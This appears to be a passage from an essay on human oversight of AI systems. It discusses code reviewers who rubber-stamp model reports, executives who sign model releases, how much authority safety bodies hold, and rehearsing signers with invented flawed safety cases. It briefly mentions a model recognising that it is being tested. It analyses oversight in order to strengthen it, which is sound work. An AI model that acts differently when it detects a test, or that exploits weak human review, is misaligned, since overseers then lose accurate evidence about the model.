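Code review could easily produce this result. The engineer in the earlier example of rare flaws, who approves 40 changes a day, receives about three seriously flawed changes a year that the model has missed. If the engineer relies mostly on the model's report and, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, notices only 5% of them, they stop one about every six years and approve the rest in their own name.

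Baum and Laux answer part of this objection by denying that such a person is an overseer. They define overseers as people who are prepared for the role and able to intervene in a way that substantially reduces risk. They argue that a well-prepared person with a switch can provide more protection than a person who has to click "approve" every time. Green also proposed demanding more of institutions, by having agencies produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works and submit it to public review before adopting an algorithm.

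Another reply is that signing a release differs from approving the fortieth code change of the day. An executive can postpone the launch, pay for more tests or hire more reviewers, so it is fair to hold them responsible for the result. Knowing they will have to answer for it may also lead them to ask harder questions. This is plausible, but executives also profit from releases, and they may fear blame less than they fear falling behind a competitor. Baum and Laux recommend independent oversight at another level when the person running a process also has to oversee it. A board committee or an outside assessor could provide this.

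Both replies work only if the person has the information, time, competence and authority to affect the outcome. Signers should see the main test results, staff objections and a list of what nobody tested, as well as any model-written summary. They need this material well before launch, while they can still ask for another experiment, because one evening is not enough to properly judge a safety case that took four person-months to review.

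Competence may have to come from a group, since few people understand all three of cyberattacks, biology and how tests can mislead. Authority is the condition that companies can most easily leave out. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. METR's right to publish its findings about Anthropic puts pressure on the company but doesn't let METR stop a release.

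Releases are too rare to show whether the signers are good at their job. A company could rehearse by giving them an invented safety case with a serious flaw, such as a test that the model had clearly recognised as a test, and seeing whether they find the flaw and refuse to sign. One rehearsal every three months would give eight results in two years. Even if the signers caught all eight flaws, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 31%. If they approved most of the flawed cases, the company would know that their signatures were adding little safety.
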